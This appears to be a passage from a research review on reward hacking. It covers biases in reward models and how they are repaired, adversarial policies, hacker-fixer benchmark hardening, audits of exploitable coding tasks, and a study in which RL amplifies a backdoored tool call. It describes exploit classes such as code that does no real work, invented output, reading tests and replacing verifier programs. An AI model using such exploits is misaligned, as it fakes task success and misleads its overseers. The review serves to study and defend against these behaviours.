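| Verbosity padding | Repeats the 70% figure in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect around" with more formal wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the 68% figure from the question |
| Scope broadening | Brings in precision and recall, which the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
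| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

Language models routinely write like this, so adopting these behaviours probably shifts a policy by very few nats. Whether they count as gaming depends on context. Stating a confidence level is useful if the writer has grounds for it, and restating a question can help clarify what the user meant.

He and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took pairs of answers ranked by humans and had GPT-4o write one of the biases into the worse answer. A separate call to GPT-4o checked that the other answer was still better and did not show the bias. Between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model passed this check. They trained each model further on its pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table gives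 the models' accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model and benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
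| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used only ordinary pairs, produced most of the gain for two of the models: 4.6 of the 7.6 points for FsfairX and 6.0 of the 8.5 for RM-Mistral-7B. The bias pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench. They added less than half a point on either benchmark for the Skywork model, which started out the strongest. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than two points for all three reward models.

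He and colleagues showed that the explainer can find behaviours that change a reward model's score, and that training on those behaviours makes some reward models harder to fool on a benchmark. They did not train a policy on the original or repaired rewards.

### Biases in strong reward models

Better reward models don't always have fewer biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model that scored gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers. They also tested the DeBERTa model from the dog-fighting example.

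To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. They had a language model expand correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The DeBERTa model was much more likely to score the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, including some of the best, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

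Expressions of doubt lowered scores too. Fein et al. put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this opening and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although the hedged version is more honest. He et al. had found that stating a precise confidence level could raise a score. The two studies used different reward models, but together their results suggest that sounding calibrated may lead to higher scores than admitting doubt.

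Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a user's suggestion to the prompt, using only questions that the reward model otherwise got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time, with the leading Skywork model at 31%. They also found that an answer's position in a list affected its score, and that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

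Some of these biases have a simple repair. Let h be the reward model's internal activations for a response, just before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over examples with a feature, such as hedging, subtracted the average over examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along p. The repair reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and the position bias in three of the models, with little loss of general accuracy. It failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

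Fein and colleagues ran best-of-64 as a partial check on what optimisation would select. For general prompts, the repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Best-of-64 applies only mild optimisation pressure, since it moves at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy. Fein and colleagues did not examine what policies learn from these rewards in reinforcement learning.

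### What two policies learned

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did train policies. Their repair is closely related to Fein and colleagues'. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h plus a constant, then

w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

so removing a direction from the activations is the same as removing it from the weights. Liu and colleagues edit the weights. They find their directions differently, from the way activations vary with attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and they adjust how much of each direction to remove. For a new dataset, their program selects the attributes that most affect the scores there.

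"Reward Hacking as Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse" trained two small policies with GRPO, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and once with an edited copy. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the results from 1 to 10 and also scored them for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
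| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is the most direct evidence that a policy learns a bias of this kind from a reward model. The two training runs for each policy used the same reward model apart from its final weights, so the edit probably caused the difference in verbosity. RM-Mistral-7B is also the model in which He and colleagues found verbosity padding. Together, the two papers link a counterfactual test to later training, although Liu and colleagues named their attributes in advance and did not set out to check that test.

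The same reward had different effects on the two policies. It raised verbosity by 0.21 in Qwen3-4B, with almost no gain in quality, but by only 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama policy was wordier to begin with, so its verbosity may have had less room to rise. Its sycophancy rose more, though from a low level. No test of the reward model alone could have predicted these differences, because the reward model was the same for both policies. With one reward model, two policies and one judge, the experiment is too small to show which result is more typical.

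### Training a model to find failures

The methods so far edit existing responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write new responses that a reward model overvalues. They used a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If a response scores above a threshold on the target reward model, R₁, the adversarial policy receives

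R₁ − k · R₂

where R₂ is the score from the second reward model and k is usually greater than 1. A response below the threshold receives less than any response above it. The policy thus learns to write text that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked human judges to compare responses. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the judges thought was worse. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary policy on each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

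| Target | Success of adversarial policy | Success of over-trained ordinary policy | A flaw found by the adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-340B | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

The flaws were largely specific to each reward model. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. The method explains part of this, because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model as R₂ and so searched for text that the 70B model would score low. The attack on the 70B model used a different second model, so its failure to transfer to the 340B model is better evidence that the flaws differ. Developers who want to know a reward model's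 flaws should therefore test that model rather than a similar one.

Ordinary policies produced far fewer successful attacks, even after too much training, so the attacks are not reliable forecasts of how ordinary policies will behave. Adversarial training rewards a policy for writing text that gets a low score from the second reward model, R₂, and ordinary training does not. In a separate experiment with a simulated true reward, Bukharin and colleagues found that an over-trained policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The adversarial search also cannot find flaws that both reward models share.

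Still, the attacks helped repair reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data of smaller reward models as rejected responses. Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with conventional ones. This suggests that the attacks have something in common with ordinary reward hacking, but it does not show that a policy trained with an unrepaired reward model would have stopped using punctuation.

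Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training a separate attacker for each reward. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a policy trained on human preferences with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, their program considers the k tokens that this policy would most probably write next and picks the one that maximises

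r(x, text so far) + α · ln π(token)

where π is the probability under the swapped policy and α sets the balance. This resembles the training objective with a KL penalty, but the cost here measures how unusual a token is for a deliberately bad policy, so a cheap failure in this search may be an expensive one for the reference policy. Using the reference policy instead would give the right costs, but the program would then need another way to make sure that the responses were bad.

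They also ran the search in reverse, to find good responses with low scores. On two safety datasets, this worked better than editing along Jiang and colleagues' attributes. But attribute edits and even random changes did about as well as the search at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones that matter for reward hacking. The extra guidance from the reward model therefore helped least with the responses that a forecast of exploits would have to find.

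Pathmanathan and Huang used both kinds of failure to retrain the reward model, adding 4,253 pairs to the 42,537 in one dataset. On average, the retrained reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings. Accuracy on unedited test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. They then optimised policies on the original and retrained rewards in three ways, including best-of-16 and reinforcement learning. Policies optimised on the retrained rewards gave slightly less harmful responses of similar readability. As with Bukharin and colleagues, this tests whether the repair helps, but not whether a policy optimised on the original reward would have learned the particular failures that the search found.

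### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a calculation that could replace some of this searching. They adapt a model from economics in which a worker neglects tasks that the employer does not measure. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity. Effort e_i produces an amount g(e_i) of quality i, with diminishing returns. The designers give quality i a weight of w_i, and the reward gives it a weight of r_i. The policy behaves as if its own weight were

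λ · r_i + (1 − λ) · w_i

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, and not the designers' aims, drives its behaviour. If the reward does not cover a quality at all, only the second term remains. The distortion index D_i is the policy's weight divided by the designers' weight w_i.

Wang and Huang state that, for a quality the reward covers, the policy puts in more effort than the designers want if D_i > 1 and less if D_i < 1. Neither claim is true in general. For a counterexample, suppose there are three qualities, each with w = 1, and a budget of 3. The reward gives weights of 1.2 and 5 to the first two and does not cover the third. Let λ = 0.5 and g(e) = 2√e.

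The best allocation gives every quality the same marginal value of effort, which economists call the budget multiplier, μ. The slope of g is 1/√e, so the policy's effort on a quality is its weight squared, divided by μ². The weights are 1.1, 3 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 10.46. The efforts must sum to 3, so μ² is 10.46 ÷ 3 and μ is about 1.87. The designers value the qualities equally, so they would put one unit of effort into each, with a multiplier of 1.

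| Quality | Weight in the reward | D | Effort the designers want | Effort the policy puts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 3 | Not covered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

The reward overvalues quality 1, yet the policy neglects it, because quality 2 pays so much better. The correct comparison follows from the two conditions for the best allocation. The policy puts more effort into a quality than the designers want exactly when the slope of g is lower at the policy's choice than at theirs:

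μ_policy / (D_i · w_i) < μ_designers / w_i

which simplifies to

D_i > μ_policy / μ_designers

In the example, this ratio is 1.87, so an index of 1.1 is too low and an index of 3 is high enough.

The other claim fails if both rewards are ten times smaller, at 0.12 and 0.5. All three indices are then below 1, which would mean too little effort on every quality. But the policy still has three units to allocate, and it puts 1.5 of them into quality 2. Wang and Huang's claim that a higher index always means more effort holds only if the designers weight the qualities equally. For example, a quality with D = 2 and w = 1 gets less effort than one with D = 1 and w = 4.

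The index remains partly valid after the correction. The two allocations use the same total effort, so the ratio of multipliers always lies between the lowest and highest values of D. If every quality gets some effort and the indices are not all equal, the quality with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. Wang and Huang's main theorem, that a policy neglects what the reward does not cover, therefore still holds. The ratios r_i/w_i are enough to identify the two extremes, but classifying the qualities in between also requires λ and the shape of g.

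Some of these numbers can be estimated before training. Wang and Huang suggest estimating r_i from the reward model's gradients or by making small changes to responses, much as He and colleagues do, and w_i by asking experts or users. But they would estimate λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation, which requires a model already trained on the reward.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because designers must check how tools work together as well as how each one works. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Designers who could check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The lower coverage may do less harm than these figures suggest, since effort on one quality often improves others.

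Nobody appears to have tested the index on a trained policy, and Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. They show that it fits sycophancy and overlong answers, but researchers already knew about both. The index ranks qualities using only the reward and the designers' weights, so the ranking is the same for every policy. Wang and Huang's model has no reference policy from which to measure how far a behaviour has to move, and it gives no way to predict Liu and colleagues' finding that the same reward made Qwen3-4B much wordier but Llama-3.2-3B hardly any wordier.

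## Searching for exploits in tests and training environments

A test suite returns only pass or fail, with no gradient to show which small change would help. To find its weaknesses, researchers ask a capable model to pass the tests without doing the work. One audit from 2026 found exploits in 16% of its tasks, and another found them in 22%. Stronger attackers found many more. It is much less certain that a model would find the same exploits during training. In a controlled comparison, small models trained on faulty tests earned reward for wrong programs, but they had already been making those mistakes.

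### Find, confirm and repair

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, follow much the same four steps:

1. A language model, the hacker, tries to earn full reward without solving the task.
2. A second check decides whether a successful attempt really cheated. Some hackers solve the task honestly despite their instructions.
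3. Another model, the fixer, edits the verifier to reject the exploit.
4. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails under the edited verifier, the program discards the edit.

The cycle then repeats, since closing one exploit can lead the hacker to another. It stops when the hacker runs out of attempts or the budget runs out.

The fourth step matters because a verifier that rejects everything has no exploits. Zhong and colleagues showed this by accident on KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save computation, they replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. The repairs cut the success rate of a stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 76% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected all of that model's honest solutions. With two of the new checks relaxed, the verifier still blocked the attacks, and the honest success rate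 returned to 98%.

Zeng and colleagues run the verifier in a separate sandbox that receives only listed output files. Each repair must also pass a review, and the repaired verifier must accept a stored set of honest solutions and let a fresh solver finish the task. On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks fell from 70% to 12%. Its honest success rate fell from 93% to 91%, but it fell to 71% when the researchers left out the checks on repairs. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, 63% of its attacks still succeeded after the repairs.

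### Two counts of the same attacks

Zhong and colleagues attacked 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks before repairing anything. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts, but didn't show the models the verifiers' code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a language-model judge classified 3,632 as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In all, 323 tasks (16%) were exploitable, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0.

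Zeng and colleagues report 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 (22%), and 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. This appears to be the same audit, because the attackers and the numbers of passing attempts and exploits are the same. The smaller task total leaves out 108 duplicates. Both papers count 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, the largest benchmark, but the count for the other benchmarks rises from 85 to 171. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the increase in their account of the audit.

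In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released the attempts as a dataset. They first found possible exploits in 395 tasks, then attacked those tasks again and confirmed exploits in 331. Even the first count is below 409, so 16% to 18% is the better-supported figure for these three attackers.

That figure does not hold for stronger models. Before any repairs, Opus 5 found an exploit in 87% of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks within three attempts.

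The table shows the five commonest classes of exploit in the dataset. One attempt can belong to several classes.

| Class of exploit | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Code that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 |
| Invented output | 1,071 |
| Meeting the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 |
| Reading the tests or the answers | 529 |
| Replacing programs that the verifier relies on | 428 |

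### Confirming exploits by running them

A judge can mistake an honest solution for an exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses a stricter check on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A patch counts as an exploit only if it passes the tests and behaves differently from the task's reference fix. The check first compares the text of the two patches, then runs both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model wrote.

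The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had to propose patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Its patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks, and the first version of the audit, in June 2026, counted all 14 as exploitable (28.6%). But on three of them the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, so the corrected rate is 11 of 49 (22.4%).

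With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate was 57.8%. It dropped to 32.0% when the attacker no longer saw an excerpt of the reference fix, which is closer to a policy's situation in training. In that setting, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches matched the reference fix, although it was told not to solve the problem. It may have remembered some of these fixes from training, but when a fix is only a line or two long, solving the problem may be the easiest way to pass.

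A patch can also differ from the reference fix without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Repairs need the same scrutiny. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed when run on the correct fix. In a run that didn't check new tests against the correct fix, a language-model judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

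### A change without a cost

A confirmed exploit is like a Yes from Kothari and colleagues' procedure, because it proves that a change in behaviour can win the reward. A failed search is like an Abstain, because a different hacker might still succeed. Zhong and colleagues call a task "robust against the current hacker" when the hacker runs out of attempts.

Unlike recourse tools, these searches usually don't return a cost. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an agent that scans a benchmark for known types of flaw and builds an exploit that gets the highest score without solving any problems. BenchJack looks for the largest gain and doesn't penalize unusual behaviour.

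Repeated attempts can be used to estimate an exploit's cost, but only for the model and prompt that produced them. An exploit that appears in 70% of attempts by a model instructed to cheat has a cost of 0.36 nats (−ln 0.7) for that model, but a policy in training has no such instructions. EleutherAI tested two models both with and without a request to find exploits. The cost was about 1.0 nats with the request. Without it, the cost was 1.4 nats for one model and more than 3.0 for the other. Forecasting therefore also requires measuring how often the reference policy uses the exploit under the ordinary training prompt.

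Access to the verifier's code creates a similar gap. On one KernelBench task, hackers that could read the code cheated twice by slowing down the reference program that the verifier timed theirs against. None of 49 attempts without the code did this. A true rate of up to about 6% is consistent with this result, so for hackers without the code, the exploit's cost could be only 3 nats, or high enough to put it practically out of reach.

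### Exploits that nobody asked for

Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker is unlikely to miss exploits that a policy from the same generation of models would find, because the two would come up with similar exploits. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the policy would use each exploit unprompted.

Reports from real training runs suggest a different mix of exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that mainly recovered existing solutions from a project's version history or from copies of the code left in the environment. The Qwen Team's model did much the same. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments, and the reward hacks they list include leaked reference answers and lookup tables. In *Terminal Wrench*, where the attackers were told to cheat, only 15% of exploits involved reading tests or answers, while 62% involved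 code that did no real work. The environments differ, so this comparison is rough.

Rajan provides a closer comparison on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Sonnet 5.5, with one or two attempts at each task, found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models that had simply tried to solve the tasks, excluding tasks that already had repairs. Twelve patches (0.9%), from eight tasks, were wrong. Sonnet 5.5's search had found no exploits in those eight tasks.

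Wrong patches also get into training data. The developers of one coding agent trained it on attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts, and a language model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One patch recognised the exact case that the test checked, which is the sort of trick a hacker might use on request. Others were incomplete or careless. A search for deliberate cheating may miss these mistakes, even though they earn the same reward.

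### Training on leaky tests

The June version of Rajan's audit called for an experiment on how faulty tests affect a policy. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and specified the main analyses in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem, many of which catch programs that the original tests accept.

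Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 250 of these problems for 400 steps, without a KL penalty. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and five matching runs rewarded it for passing the extra ones. On 292 held-out problems, the runs with the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a meaningful loss.

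The faulty tests inflated the reward. The group trained on them appeared to succeed 8.37 points more often during training, with no matching difference on the held-out problems. The share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 15.3% before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. About half of the programs that failed were wrong, and most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or differences in convention.

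This fits the earlier result that the optimal policy keeps the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviours. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a wrong program that passes gets the same reinforcement as a correct one. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, only false positives passed and they got all the reinforcement, but the share of false positives still did not grow.

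Zhang could also predict which problems would reward wrong programs, without asking any model to cheat. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. Among the programs that passed the original tests, Zhang measured the share that failed the extra ones. The table compares this share with what happened in training, for the Qwen model and two others.

| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
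|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the shares before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on problems flagged in advance | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

This kind of sampling also gives a cost: if 2 of 16 programs pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, that behaviour has a probability of about 1 in 8, or a cost of 2.1 nats. But 16 samples are too few to find rare errors, and training produced false positives on 74 problems where sampling had found none.

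The experiment shows that ordinary gaps in a test suite can do little measurable harm to small models on short problems, but not that exploits are harmless. The models wrote single functions, and a scan of the rewarded false positives found no signs of deliberate cheating, so training had no developed exploit to reinforce. The 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth in false positives, although the Llama test could easily have missed a small rise. A larger model with command-line access could behave quite differently.

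### Measuring what a search misses

The recall of a search is the share of existing exploits that it finds, and repeating the search gives a first estimate of it. In three separate runs, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 of Rajan's 49 tasks, and in 35 different tasks altogether. On average, a single run therefore found exploits in at most 81% of the tasks that this attacker could exploit. But repeated runs cannot reveal exploits that the attacker always misses.

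Planting known exploits gets around this problem. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to text-based games and hid opportunities to cheat in it, such as a file containing the answer. For each planted exploit, they define a function

h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the exploit, and 0 otherwise

A program evaluates h at every step, so no judge is needed to measure how often models use the planted exploits. Each attempt lasted three games, and the 12 models tested used at least one exploit in an average of 17% of attempts.

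*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did the same with 89 real command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder with a notice not to explore it, and recorded every access. Under the normal prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 30 of 87 completed tasks. These rates are lower bounds on cheating, because the program detects only planted exploits.

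Both studies measure how often models cheat. No published work appears to have used planted exploits to measure an audit's recall, the share of exploits it finds. The calculation would be simple. Suppose an auditor plants 100 exploits of one class, and the search finds 60 of them along with 30 natural exploits of the same class. Recall is 60%, so there are probably about 50 natural exploits, 20 of which the search missed.

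This assumes that planted exploits are as easy to find as natural ones. A folder of answers may be much easier to find than a subtle fault in a test, so the estimate could be too optimistic. Recall could also vary by class. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared four models across benchmarks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often with planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass them only by cheating.

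When we predict what training will reinforce, the exploits that a policy uses most should count most. Suppose a search finds nine planted exploits, each of which the reference policy uses in 0.1% of attempts, but misses a tenth that it uses in 1.1%. The search has found 90% of the exploits but only 45% of their expected use. A hack-verifiable environment can measure both percentages, because it can record which exploits the search finds and how often the reference policy uses each one without being asked to cheat.

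## Whether cost predicts which exploits appear and when

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the fourth premise, that an exploit's cost predicts whether and when it appears in training. When several exploits earn the same reward under the same conditions, the more common ones tend to take over sooner. But the same exploit can take over at very different times in different training runs, and in one set of coding experiments a rare exploit overtook a more common one. Developers can predict the timing better by fitting a simulator to smaller runs or by questioning the model as it trains, but they must already know the exploit to use either method.

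### Six words in a forest

The most direct test is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training runs. The company had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct, write stories about an ancient forest. Each run gave a hidden reward for one word that the prompt did not mention. Using the rewarded word is a crude exploit, but a program can detect it with certainty.

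The table converts each word's starting frequency p to a cost of −ln p.

| Word | Stories with the word before training | Cost | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0.2 nats | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 2.5 nats | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 4.2 nats | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 5.4 nats | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 5.8 nats | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 6.4 nats | More than 100 |

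The words appeared in exactly the order that cost predicts. The frequencies alone would give the same order, so converting them to nats matters only for predicting how long each word takes. Cost predicts those times less well. The cost of "Tuesday" is about 1.5 times that of "midnight", but "Tuesday" took more than 5.5 times as long and was still at 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, helps explain the gap. Its model uses the rule behind Sinha and colleagues' equation, that each training step changes a behaviour's logit (the number the policy converts into a probability) in proportion to p · a, the behaviour's probability times its advantage. A rare word that earns a reward of 1 when everything else earns 0 has an advantage close to 1. Its logit rises at a rate proportional to p and its probability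 at a rate proportional to p², so the time it needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/p. By this rule, Tuesday should take about ten times as long as midnight. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, which helps rare behaviour and would reduce the ratio to about three. The measured ratio probably lies between three and ten.

Prime Intellect says the delay levels off for words below 1%. Ocean and copper fit this pattern, but Tuesday does not, because it was half as common as copper and took more than twice as long. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages would fit a sample of 640 stories in which Tuesday appeared once, copper twice and ocean three times. With that sample, a 95% confidence interval for Tuesday's cost would run from about 4.7 to 10.1 nats.

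Training for one word sometimes made others more common. Training for "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, as the model moved from fairy tales to adventure stories. Training for "copper" had almost no such effect, since copper keys and copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest. The least-cost policy would also make other words common if they are common in stories that contain "Tuesday". Developers could therefore get some idea of an exploit's side effects by looking at the few outputs of the reference policy that already contain it.

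Reinforcement learning can amplify rare behaviour in larger models too. Yiming Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, gave Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a hidden habit of calling an outside tool that an attacker controls. Before reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded 0–0.2% of the time, which corresponds to a cost of at least 6.2 nats. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an unmodified reward raised the success rate to 40–98% on the kind of inputs used in training and 13–30% on held-out ones.

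The tool can always return correct answers, so calling it earns more reward than the model's own attempts. In the earlier experiment with leaky test suites, wrong programs that passed the tests earned the same reward as correct ones, and their share did not grow. A high cost delays an exploit, but the exploit can still become the model's main strategy if it earns more reward than solving the task honestly.

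### One word at five speeds

Prime Intellect also varied the task while keeping the exploit the same. The prompts asked for a short text that met several conditions, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward was

(1 − w) · score on the conditions + w · (1 if the text contains "silver", otherwise 0)

where w is the weight of the hidden part. The five runs in the table used the same prompts and differed only in how the conditions counted.

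| How the conditions counted | Score on the conditions | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| The text had to meet all of them | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

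The cost of "silver" was the same in every run because the model and prompts were the same, yet the slowest takeover took twice as long as the fastest. The fastest was on the task the model could not do. This loosely resembles the earlier difficult coding prompt, where the exploit took over because honest solutions were so rare. On that prompt, however, the exploit replaced honest work, whereas here a text can meet the conditions and also contain "silver".

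The cost formula does not explain why very easy tasks also sped up the takeover, because it does not predict speed. If the word does not affect the score for the conditions, the formula predicts the same final share of "silver" in all five runs.

Prime Intellect attributes both results to competition between the two parts of the reward. The model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt gets the same score on the conditions, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden word is left to learn.

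The effect can be large. Suppose that w is 0.2, that 5% of texts contain "silver", and that training divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. If all texts score the same on the conditions, a text with "silver" is 4.4 standard deviations above average. If the scores on the conditions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a text with "silver" is only 2.1 standard deviations above average. How quickly an exploit spreads therefore depends partly on how much honest attempts differ from one another, and the exploit's cost does not measure that variation.

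The exploit spread faster when one experiment added a condition that conflicted with it. The condition was that no word could contain the letter v, so any text with "silver" lost points on the conditions. Prime Intellect suggests that so many words contain a v that the score on the conditions stopped rising, so the hidden word became the easier way to gain points.

An instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours also sped up the takeover. On the 1B model, "silver" took off at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it. On a 3B model, the figures were 53 and 66. Cost may explain this, since mentioning metals, even to forbid them, could make "silver" more likely from the start. Measuring the word's frequency under both prompts before training would test this. But some of these differences may be due to chance. A prompt that allowed the model to optimise for any scoring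 pattern sped up the takeover on the 1B model, but the 3B model with that prompt did not reach takeover within 100 steps.

### Simulating a training run

Since cost alone does not determine when an exploit takes over, Deng and colleagues tried to learn the timing from earlier runs. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs use an exploit. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems with one of two loopholes:

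- Overwrite: the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code, but does not show the function. A model can write its own version, and the reward accepts a pass from it.
- Lazy: the reward accepts code that passes only the examples in the prompt, so a model can hard-code their answers.

The full dataset contains 325 runs under 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each prompt. The runs produced more than 19.3 million outputs and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

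Their simulator, SimHack, does not model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it tracks the probability of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. It then repeats three steps:

1. Select the prompts that the recipe schedules next.
2. Draw outcomes for them from the current probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for every prompt.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α · old probabilities + β

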